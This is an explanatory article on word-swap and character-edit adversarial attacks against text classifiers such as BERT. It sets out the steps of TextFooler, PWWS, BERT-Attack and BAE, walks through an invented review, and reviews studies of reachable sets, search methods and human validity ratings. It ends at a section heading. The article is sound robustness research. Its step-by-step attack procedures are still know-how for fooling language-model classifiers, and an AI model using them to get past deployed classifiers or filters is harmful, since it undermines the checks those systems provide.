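# Limits of word-swap and character-edit attacks as tests of text classifiers

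## How does a substitution attack on a text classifier work?

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review as positive or negative, and a news classifier labels an article as world, sports, business or science. Researchers test how far they can rely on such a model by making a small change to a text that should not affect its correct label, then checking whether the model still assigns that label. The changed text is an adversarial example if its correct label has stayed the same and the model classified the original correctly but misclassifies the changed version. The model under attack is called the target model.

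A substitution attack replaces words or edits characters inside words, but leaves the sentence structure alone. The idea comes from computer vision, where research in 2013 showed that small, well-chosen changes to an image can fool a neural network. In a much-used illustration, a classifier mistakes a pig for an airliner after someone adds noise that people can't see. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains that text has no close equivalent, because two different strings look different (NLP is natural language processing, and TextAttack is a software library for running such attacks). Researchers have therefore settled for similarity, either in appearance, as with a typo or two, or in meaning, as with a near-synonym.

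Write f for the classifier, x for the original text and x′ for the changed one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the attack TextFooler, require two things of an adversarial example:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same definition but also requires that the classifier labelled x correctly. Neither condition mentions the correct label of x′. A program cannot look up that label, so it checks a similarity score instead, on the assumption that a text this close to the original has the same correct label.

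Tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one while meeting its own constraints. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, the classifier had already misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews, so the attack skipped those. It succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%, and failed on 29. Many papers instead give after-attack accuracy, the share of all texts in the test that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack. In this example, that is 29 of 200, or 14.5%. The two rates don't add up to 100% because their denominators differ.

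### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each number of its input. To estimate the effect of a swap, the attacker multiplies the gradient by the difference between the new word's vector and the old one's. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, notes that this takes a single backward pass through the model but assumes the error grows almost linearly around the text. The change from one word's vector to another's can be too large for that assumption to hold. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that needs no gradients, and compares it with a gradient method given the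 same synonyms. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, a small convolutional network's accuracy fell to 37.43% under the gradient method and 5.50% under PWWS.

More often, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can only submit texts and read the probability the model gives each label. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, call this the soft-label black-box setting. Each submission is a query. The four attacks that recur in this literature, TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, all rely on these probabilities.

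An attacker who sees only the label, not its probability, cannot produce the word ranking that all four attacks depend on. Suppose that deleting one word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.70. The label stays "positive", so the attacker cannot tell that the word mattered. One workaround is to train a stand-in model on similar data, attack that, and try the resulting examples on the real target, but they do not always fool it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a word-level convolutional network still correctly classified 84.1% of the altered IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had fooled another model.

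### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper behind the library, describe every attack of this kind as a combination of four parts.

The goal function defines when an attack succeeds. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. The two goals are the same when there are only two labels.

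The transformation supplies the changes that the attack may try. In a word-swap attack, it returns a candidate set of replacement words for each position in the text. Depending on the attack, these words may come from a thesaurus, a space of word vectors, or a language model.

Constraints rule out candidates that look unacceptable. They may require the same part of speech or a minimum similarity of meaning, or limit the share of words changed. Many attacks also forbid changes to stop words such as "the" and "when".

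The last part of an attack is the search method, which decides which words to change, in what order, and which candidates to keep. If a text has ten replaceable words with fifty candidates each, and any word can also be left alone, there are 51 to the power of 10 possible texts, or more than 10¹⁷, which is far too many to test on a model. Most attacks therefore use a greedy search, which picks the swap that looks best at one position, keeps it and moves to the next. Genetic algorithms, which repeatedly modify and combine a population of changed texts, explore more widely but need many more queries. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, report that a genetic attack used 6,493 queries per IMDB review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler, and still did less damage.

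New attacks often change only one or two parts of an earlier attack. TextFooler and the genetic attack, for example, draw their candidate replacement words from the same space of word vectors.

### TextFooler, from ranking to replacement

Jin and colleagues built TextFooler to attack BERT, a language model that researchers fine-tune (train further) for tasks such as classification. They attacked a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, as well as older and smaller networks.

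1. Delete each word of the text in turn and query the model. The word's importance is the drop in the probability of the correct label. If the deletion alone changes the label, add the rise in the probability of the new one.
2. Sort the words by importance and remove stop words from the list.
3. For the word at the top, collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among word vectors, provided that their cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7.
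4. Discard candidates with a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and discard it if the new sentence is not similar enough to the old one.
6. Query the model with the sentences that are left. If one or more of them change the label, take the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, if any lowers it at all, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

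If the list runs out before the label changes, the attack on that text has failed.

Steps 3 and 5 both use vectors to compare meaning. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such vectors, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|), and equals 1 when they point the same way. Ordinary embeddings place "fast" and "slow" close together because they appear in similar contexts, so a nearby word can have the opposite meaning. TextFooler therefore uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted after training to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

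Step 5 does the same for sentences. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate neural network, turns a passage into one vector, and the cosine between two such vectors is the sentence-embedding similarity. How strict the check is depends on which passages are compared. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, report that TextFooler encodes only the swapped word and seven words on either side, or 15 words of a review that may run to 200. Jin and colleagues describe comparing the new sentence with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version already changed so far, so small losses of similarity can add up from swap to swap.

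On IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking in steps 1 and 2. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR was 68.3%. The sentence-similarity check weakens the attack, though to a smaller degree. Without it, accuracy on MR would have fallen to 6.2%.

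In a TextFooler example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT sentiment classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When the attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

### The greedy search on an invented review

Here is the procedure on a ten-word review. The review is invented, and so is every probability and similarity score that goes with it.

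"A clumsy plot, but superb acting and a moving finale."

The classifier gives this text a 0.91 probability of being positive, which is the correct label. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.58, so "superb" has an importance score of 0.33. "Moving" scores 0.17, "acting" 0.03, and "plot" and "finale" 0.01 each. Deleting "clumsy" raises the probability to 0.96, so it scores −0.05 and ranks last. The remaining words are stop words, which the attack skips.

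The attack starts with "superb". Assume that four candidates have passed the word-similarity and part-of-speech filters, and that the sentence-similarity threshold is 0.84.

| Word | Candidate | Similarity to original review (invented) | Probability of "positive" (invented) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | 0.96 | 0.90 | smaller drop, discarded |
| superb | magnificent | 0.94 | 0.83 | smaller drop, discarded |
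| superb | sumptuous | 0.88 | 0.66 | largest drop, kept |
| superb | lush | 0.79 | no query | below the threshold |
| moving | poignant | 0.88 | 0.70 | label unchanged |
| moving | touching | 0.87 | 0.61 | label unchanged |
| moving | stirring | 0.86 | 0.47 | label changes, accepted |
| moving | shifting | 0.85 | 0.38 | label changes, but less similar |

No replacement for "superb" brings the probability below 0.5, so the attack keeps "sumptuous" and moves on to "moving". Two candidates, "shifting" and "stirring", change the label. "Shifting" lowers the probability more, but the rule for the final swap is to choose the sentence more similar to the original, so the attack ends with "A clumsy plot, but sumptuous acting and a stirring finale." The classifier labels this negative, though most people would still read it as a favourable review with slightly odd wording.

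The attack took 18 queries: one for the original text, ten for the deletions and seven for the candidates. Trying every combination of the candidates that passed the threshold would have meant testing 19 changed texts instead of seven. The saving is small with two words, but with ten there would be too many combinations to try.

The acceptance rule also favors damage over readability at every swap before the last. The algorithm takes the most damaging candidate that clears the threshold, which is why it chose "sumptuous" over "excellent", and it chooses by similarity only at the final swap. If "stirring" had not changed the label, the attack would have accepted "a shifting finale", which relies on the wrong sense of "moving".

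### Where the other attacks get their words

PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, takes candidate replacements from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. It replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class. After such a swap, the topic label of a news story may well still be correct, but the story reports something different. Ren and colleagues accept this as a slight change of meaning. PWWS has no similarity check beyond the choice of synonyms and names.

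Its contribution lies in the order of replacement. For each word wᵢ in a text x with correct label y, the algorithm computes a saliency, the drop in the label's probability when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place:

Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown)

It then tries all the synonyms of wᵢ and records the largest drop that any of them causes, ΔPᵢ. The word's place in the queue depends on the product

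Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The softmax turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. In the invented review, "superb" has a saliency of 0.30, and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.08. "Moving" has a saliency of 0.15, and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.22. With the other eight saliencies between −0.05 and 0.03, the softmax weights are about 0.128 for "superb" and 0.111 for "moving". Multiplying each weight by the drop in probability gives scores of 0.128 × 0.08 ≈ 0.010 for "superb" and 0.111 × 0.22 ≈ 0.024 for "moving". PWWS replaces "moving" first, although the classifier relies more on "superb", because replacing "moving" lowers the probability more.

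As the example suggests, the saliency weights vary little. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, and the exponential of 0.30 is only about 1.35 times the exponential of 0, so the order in which words are replaced depends mostly on ΔP. This seems to help the attack. When Ren and colleagues ordered words by saliency alone, the attack replaced 14.38% of the words in IMDB reviews to reduce the convolutional network's accuracy to 9.64%. PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words.

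BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, use BERT in different ways to generate candidate words. BERT was originally trained to fill in hidden words, so it can propose words that suit a given context, which a thesaurus cannot.

BAE hides the word and takes BERT's top 50 guesses for the gap. The guesses fit the sentence, but nothing ties them to the word that stood there. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may well suggest "bad". A part-of-speech filter does not help, since both are adjectives, so BAE leans on the sentence encoder and requires a similarity of at least 0.8. (BAE can also insert new words, which takes it beyond pure substitution.)

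BERT-Attack finds replacements for a word by leaving it visible and collecting BERT's top predictions for its position. Li and colleagues argue that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" is just as fluent, whereas a visible "cat" pulls the predictions towards similar words. One pass through BERT also yields candidates for every position. Since BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when the task is sentiment classification. It also removes stop words from the candidates. It hides words only to rank them by how far the correct label's score falls. Chiang and Lee's overview wrongly describes BERT-Attack as hiding the word when generating candidates and BAE as leaving it visible.

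| Attack | Ranks words by | Candidates | Constraints in the original paper | Main constraints in Hauser and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | deleting each word | 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | word similarity 0.7, part of speech, sentence similarity | word similarity 0.5, sentence similarity 0.878 |
| PWWS | saliency times best probability drop | WordNet synonyms, names of the same type | none beyond the candidate source | none |
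| BERT-Attack | masking each word | BERT predictions, word visible | stop words, antonyms (sentiment only), share of words changed, sentence similarity | sentence similarity 0.2, at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE | deleting each word | 50 BERT predictions, word hidden | part of speech, sentence similarity 0.8 | sentence similarity 0.936 |

The last column comes from the versions in the TextAttack library, which depart from the papers in places. The settings greatly affect success rates. Hauser and colleagues ran all four attacks on one BERT model fine-tuned on AG News, a set of short news items. BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.43% of the texts and BAE on 14.27%. Both draw about 50 candidates from the same kind of model, and the most obvious difference between them is the similarity threshold. Roth and colleagues warn that success rates can't be used to judge which of two attacks is better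 when their constraints differ, because looser constraints always make an attack look stronger. These results therefore don't show that BERT-Attack is five times as good at finding errors, or that a classifier that withstands BAE is robust.

### Why it became the standard test

A word-swap test can run without human involvement if it has labelled texts and a model that returns probabilities. A thesaurus or neural network supplies the candidate words, and other software judges them. The test also takes little computation by the standards of such research. TextFooler needs between two and eight queries per word of text, and Li and colleagues timed BERT-Attack at 16 seconds per IMDB review, TextFooler at about 42 seconds and the genetic attack at 43 minutes.

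The method also appears to answer the basic objection to adversarial text, that changing a sentence may change its meaning. A synonym should keep the meaning by definition, and similarity scores estimate how closely the new sentence matches the original. The TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE papers also report human ratings in support, though later studies dispute how far the swaps preserve meaning.

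In 2020, TextAttack brought 16 published attacks and 82 trained models into one framework, so a researcher could run TextFooler against a BERT classifier with a single command. Before that, each attack had its own code, and papers reported results on different samples and models. The library's versions came reasonably close to published figures in many cases. On the MR dataset, its TextFooler succeeded against BERT 88.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% from Jin and colleagues' figures. TextAttack also supports adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples together with ordinary data, so researchers could use the same tool to attack a model, defend it and measure the results of both.

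Roth and colleagues describe attacks that modify individual words or characters as the predominant kind in the field. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a paper on a gradient attack against a Twitter sentiment classifier, still discusses two such attacks, BAE and BERT-Attack, as background to its own method, though one paper is weak evidence of how common they remain. TextAttack's developers noted in their documentation that all the attacks at the time made substitutions at the word or character level, and they hoped later ones would replace phrases and paraphrase whole sentences.

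## Which texts can a substitution attack never produce?

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. An adversarial example proves that the classifier makes a particular error, whereas a failed attack shows only that the search found no error among the texts it tried. All of those texts belong to the attack's reachable set, which contains every text the attack could produce from a given input under its allowed changes and constraints. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, a comparison of search algorithms for such attacks, write this set as

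S(x) = {T(x) : Cⱼ(x, T(x)) holds for every constraint j}

where T is an allowed transformation and each Cⱼ is a constraint. A failed attack is no evidence at all about texts outside S(x), and only weak evidence about texts inside it that the search did not visit.

### Counting the reachable set

*SAFER* (2020), a paper on guarantees against word swaps, gives the usual definition of the set of texts an attack can produce. The input has L words, each word has a fixed list of synonyms, and the attacker may replace at most R of the words, so every text in the set also has L words.

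The invented review "The young cast carried the whole film with warmth, wit and grace" has 12 words. Suppose each word has 10 candidate replacements and the attack may change at most three words. There are C(12, k) ways to choose which k words to change and 10ᵏ ways to replace them, so changing exactly k words gives C(12, k) × 10ᵏ texts.

| Words changed | Choices of position | Choices of candidates | Texts |
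|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 2 | 66 | 100 | 6,600 |
| 3 | 220 | 1,000 | 220,000 |
| Total | | | 226,721 |

A real attack would usually reach fewer texts. If it leaves the stop words "the", "with" and "and" unchanged, eight replaceable words remain and the total drops to 58,881. If a similarity check also rejects half the candidates for each word, the total drops to 7,741. Without the limit of three changes, the total is much larger. Yoo and colleagues' formula for W words with T candidates each, (T + 1)ᵂ − 1, gives about 3.1 trillion changed texts for all 12 words with 10 candidates each.

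Every text in the set is 12 words long, and each word is either the original or a replacement in the same position. The same is true of character edits inside words, which change a word's spelling but not its position.

### Hamming distance and edit distance

Two measures of distance make this limit precise. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The edit distance between two texts of any length is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Both can be measured in words or characters, and this section uses words.

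Every text in the example's reachable set is within Hamming distance 3 of the original, but most texts within that distance are not in the set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ texts are within that distance, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

The active sentence can be rewritten in the passive: "The whole film was carried by the young cast with warmth, wit and grace." This version has 14 words, two more than the active version, so the Hamming distance between them is undefined. The edit distance is 6, because the shortest sequence of edits inserts "was" and "by" and replaces four other words. A substitution attack can replace words but not insert them, so it cannot produce this sentence, whichever synonyms it tries.

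Substitutions cannot produce any text made by inserting a word into the review, and the same vocabulary gives about 650,000 ways to insert just one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), who develop guarantees based on edit distance in *CERT-ED*, note that a single inserted word voids a guarantee that covers only substitutions.

### What lies outside the set

The table below applies other changes to the same review. The examples are invented, and the distances ignore capitals and punctuation.

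| Change | Example | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Reliance it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | "The young cast carried the whole film with warmth, wit and grace at last night's screening." | undefined | 4 | on words unrelated to the opinion, or on length |
| Removed content | "The cast carried the film with warmth, wit and grace." | undefined | 2 | on words the verdict does not need |
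| Reordering | "With warmth, wit and grace, the young cast carried the whole film." | 12 | 10 | on where in the text the praise stands |
| New syntax | "The whole film was carried by the young cast with warmth, wit and grace." | undefined | 6 | on sentence patterns common in one class |
| Changed register | "Those kids totally carried it, so warm, so funny, so graceful." | undefined | 11 | on formal or informal wording that happens to go with one label |
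| Changed meaning | "The young cast carried the whole film without warmth, wit or grace." | 2 | 2 | on words of praise, whatever "without" does to them |

The last column lists possible weaknesses. A given classifier may have none of them, but substitutions cannot test for most of them. An experiment that holds length and word order fixed cannot show whether a prediction depends on either. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that token-level changes largely prevent paraphrase and changes of style. They make this point in support of their own attack, a trained paraphrase model.

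Some attacks on individual words can produce some of the texts that substitution cannot. In their survey, Roth and colleagues include insertion, deletion, reordering and merging among the possible transformations, and CLARE, an attack from 2021, combines replacements with insertions and merges. Roth and colleagues still describe word-level attacks as a whole as preserving a text's syntactic structure.

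Reordering the words in a text can expose a classifier that gives too much weight to a word's position, or one that ignores order altogether. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) includes tests of a bag-of-words classifier that averages the vectors of all the words in a review. No reordering can change that average, so the model must give the same label to "The sequel is better than the original" and "The original is better than the sequel", though only the first is favourable as a review of the sequel.

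That pair, like the last row of the table, presents a different obstacle because the two texts differ in meaning. Changing "with" to "without" and "and" to "or" takes only two swaps, so the unfavourable version is very close to the original in Hamming distance. But its correct label is negative, so a classifier that still predicts "positive" is wrong. A substitution attack succeeds only when the prediction changes, so it would record this error as a failed attempt. To find such errors, researchers need texts with known new labels, which contrast sets provide.

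### Why an attack misses an error

A substitution attack can miss a misclassified text because its allowed changes can't produce the text, because a constraint rejects it, or because the search never tries it. Substitutions can't add words, so finding a text with an extra word requires another kind of attack. A different threshold may admit a rejected text, and a better search may find one that was overlooked.

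A similarity threshold kept "lush" from reaching the classifier in the earlier ten-word review, and such thresholds can determine the result of a whole test. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) introduces TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search process but tightens its constraints. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

This fall does not mean that the stricter attack missed a real error every time. Many of the texts it rejected may have changed the meaning, which would make them invalid as adversarial examples. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that a constraint that is too strict can lose many good candidates, while one that is too loose lets in poor ones.

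Constraints can also make it hard to determine which texts an attack can reach. In an earlier genetic attack, the allowed replacement words and the language-model scores depended on the current version of the text, so one swap could change which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues avoid this by defining every allowed swap relative to the original text.

### What the search overlooks

In the 12-word example, a greedy search that tries 10 candidates at each of three positions sees at most 30 of the 226,720 changed texts. (The queries that delete words to rank them do not count, since an 11-word text is not in the set.)

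The greedy rule also makes some combinations hard to find. Suppose that replacing "young" with "youthful" or "film" with "movie" slightly raises the probability of "positive", but making both swaps lowers it to 0.45. TextFooler keeps a swap only if it lowers the probability, so it would reject each one and never try the pair.

Yoo and colleagues tested how much the search algorithm matters by changing it while keeping the candidates and constraints fixed. Greedy search with deletion ranking works like TextFooler's search. Beam search keeps the most promising texts at each step, eight in the version below. Particle swarm optimisation repeatedly changes a population of texts and combines them with the best ones found so far. The target model was BERT-base, and the candidates came from either counter-fitted word embeddings or HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning.

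| Data and candidates | Greedy, deletion ranking | Beam search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% (59 queries) | 81.2% (632) | 82.4% (2,039) |
| Yelp reviews, embeddings | 33.7% (189) | 42.7% (5,546) | 47.2% (20,279) |
| SNLI sentence pairs, embeddings | 18.5% (22) | 20.1% (18) | 20.1% (1,248) |

The percentages are attack success rates, and the queries are averages per successful attack. On MR with HowNet candidates, the greedy search missed errors on more than a quarter of the reviews that another search found within the same set. The gap was under two percentage points on SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sets there were probably very small, since a plain greedy search, which tries every available swap at each step, needed only seven queries per successful attack.

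Changing the source of candidate words made a larger difference than changing the search algorithm. On Yelp, the same greedy search succeeded on 33.7% of texts with candidates from embeddings, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. The constraints also differed somewhat, so the candidates do not account for the whole gap.

Even a better search gives only a lower bound on the number of texts with reachable errors. For short texts and few changes, researchers can check every text the attack could produce. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using a small convolutional network on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. They allowed up to three typos, each replacing a letter with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard. For "you've seen them a million times", which has 26 letters, that gives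 2,951 changed texts.

The network had been adversarially trained with HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. Huang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 74.9% when they attacked it with HotFlip again, but when they checked every reachable text, only 25.8% of the sentences were classified correctly in all their variants. In the example above, HotFlip had not found the typo "sern" for "seen", which changed the prediction from negative to positive. With synonyms instead of typos, the gap was much smaller, with accuracy of 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under the exhaustive check. The largest synonym set held 5,136 texts and the largest typo set more than 1.4 million, which probably explains much of the difference.

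Word-swap attacks on BERT can also miss many of the errors that their allowed swaps could cause. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave TextFooler and their own search the same five candidates per position and let each change up to a quarter of the words. On MR, TextFooler succeeded on 33.8% of the reviews and their search on 65.0%. They also checked all combinations of up to four swaps for a sample of 200 MR reviews, and found an error for 67.5% of them. This exhaustive check soon becomes too slow. For IMDB reviews, proving that no combination of three swaps caused an error took an average of 6,448 seconds per review, or nearly two hours.

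A classifier can get most versions of each input right and still get at least one version of almost every input wrong. Yang and colleagues found an adversarial example for 89.9% of the IMDB reviews they attacked. They then drew 5,000 random texts from each review's set of possible versions to estimate the share that BERT classified correctly, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 99.5% confidence. For 90.66% of the reviews, the estimated share was above 90%. BERT would therefore appear reliable on most texts if words were swapped at random, even though a determined attacker could fool it on about 90% of the reviews.

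### Do larger sets remove the limit?

The structural limit matters even when the reachable set is vast, as it already is for long texts. Jia and colleagues calculate that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ possible versions under their word swaps, and the largest set has 10²⁷¹. An attack could enlarge these sets by using longer candidate lists or replacing the same word several times.

Longer candidate lists help find more errors, as the HowNet results suggest. They can also produce part of a change in register, such as "flick" for "film". But even with 100 candidates for every word and no limit on changes, all of the about 10²⁴ versions of the review about the young cast have 12 words. If every word in the language were a candidate at every position, the attack could produce every 12-word text, including the reordered sentence, but not the 14-word passive.

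Once an attack can make any replacement, nothing ties the new text to the original. Roth and colleagues note in their survey that such attacks often destroy grammar and meaning, and that researchers rarely use them except at the character level. Adding the usual constraints to prevent this would again stop the attack from producing the reordered sentence. That sentence differs from the original at all 12 positions, so an attack that swaps one word at a time would have to pass through 11 partly changed sentences, and TextFooler checks similarity after every swap.

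Repeated swaps have the same problem. If "good" is replaced by a near-synonym, and that word by another, the meaning may drift a little each time. Jia and colleagues linked all neighbours of neighbours in their lists, which came from counter-fitted embeddings. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible". They therefore prohibited repeated swaps, and Yoo and colleagues also let each word change only once.

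Even a guarantee that covers every combination of permitted swaps does not extend to other texts. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network so that they could prove, for 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews, that no combination of permitted swaps would cause an error. A genetic search left the network's accuracy at 75.0%, so the search can have missed errors on at most 0.8% of the reviews. The proof does not cover reviews with even one word added or removed, and Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work.

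## Do successful word swaps expose real errors?

An attack program counts its successes without anyone reading the new texts. If the swaps turned a favourable review into an unfavourable one, the classifier was right to change its prediction, and the attack exposed no error.

TextFooler's successes against a BERT sentiment classifier vary a lot in whether they expose real errors. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* includes several of them. In one lukewarm review, the attack changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the prediction went from negative to positive. The swap hardly changes the reviewer's verdict, so this looks like a real error. In another, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is strange English but still closer to praise than to criticism. In a third, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride"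 became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Most readers would call that unfavourable, as the classifier did, but the attack success rate counts it the same as the other two.

Only human readers can settle how many successful word swaps expose real errors. Some researchers asked readers whether the changed text still means the same thing, while others asked whether it still deserves the same label. Readers' answers to these two questions differ widely.

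### Ratings of meaning and stricter thresholds

In the 2020 study that printed those examples, the researchers used TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. For each pairing of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and collected ten ratings of each on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the two versions side by side with the differences highlighted. They then rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

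The papers that introduced the attacks had reported more favorable results, probably in part because of how they questioned human judges. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns that people tend to call two passages "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs. The earlier checks also used few judges. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counts two in the TextFooler paper, three each in the BERT-Attack and BAE papers, and six in the PWWS paper.

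The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, a free rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the changed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Across both attacks, 38% of the changed texts had new errors. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"). The checker flagged this type of error 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the changed versions.

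The researchers then built TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler from the previous section, using human ratings to set its thresholds. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, the points where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also required that LanguageTool find no new errors. The target in every row below is BERT-base.

| Dataset | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted |
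|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (sentence pairs, like SNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The word threshold caused most of the fall. When the researchers removed it and kept the other checks, the success rate rose back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the dataset. Removing the sentence threshold instead brought it to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points.

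Looser constraints also explain why TextFooler had seemed a stronger attack than the genetic one. When both used TextFooler's constraints on MR, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%.

The rates of 5% to 15% probably underestimate how often valid examples exist, since Hauser and colleagues found acceptable swaps below these thresholds in their own ratings.

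### From single swaps to whole attacks

Hauser and colleagues give the most pessimistic estimate, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. In 2021, they ran four attacks against BERT-base, on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. Their estimate relies on human ratings of individual swaps, not of whole attacked texts. They took 100 swaps from each attack, showed each one to Mechanical Turk workers in a short stretch of context, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". TextFooler did best of the four attacks, with 24% of its swaps passing.

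An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every one of them is acceptable. Let q be the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If the swaps in a text are independent of each other, an attack with i swaps is valid with probability qⁱ, and the overall share of valid attacks is

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

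With q = 0.24 and three swaps, the probability is 0.24³ ≈ 1.4%. The table gives the same calculation for all four attacks, with the paper's final estimates.

| Attack | One swap acceptable | Two swaps, both acceptable | Three swaps, all acceptable | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 5.8% | 1.4% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% | slightly less than 4% |
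| BERT-Attack | 7% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 2% |
| BAE | 3% | 0.09% | 0.003% | about 1% |

The final estimates are higher than the three-swap figures because some attacks need only one or two swaps. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, 26% of its successful attacks on Yelp and 11% of those on AG News changed no more than two words.

The reliability of the last column depends on the independence assumption. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false, since each swap affects the next, but argue that the true figures are probably even lower, partly because a reader who sees several changes in a sentence is less likely to accept it, even if each change would be acceptable alone. That is plausible, but dependence can also raise the figures. Suppose every attack made three swaps and all the acceptable swaps fell in the same texts, perhaps because some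 sentences have many words with good synonyms. Then 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. The estimate of 96% to 99% is therefore an extrapolation, and only ratings of complete texts could confirm it. TextFooler's complete texts averaged 3.28 out of 5 in the 2020 study, which also suggests that many fail, though an average that high would be unlikely if nearly all of them failed badly.

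### Why automatic checks let bad swaps through

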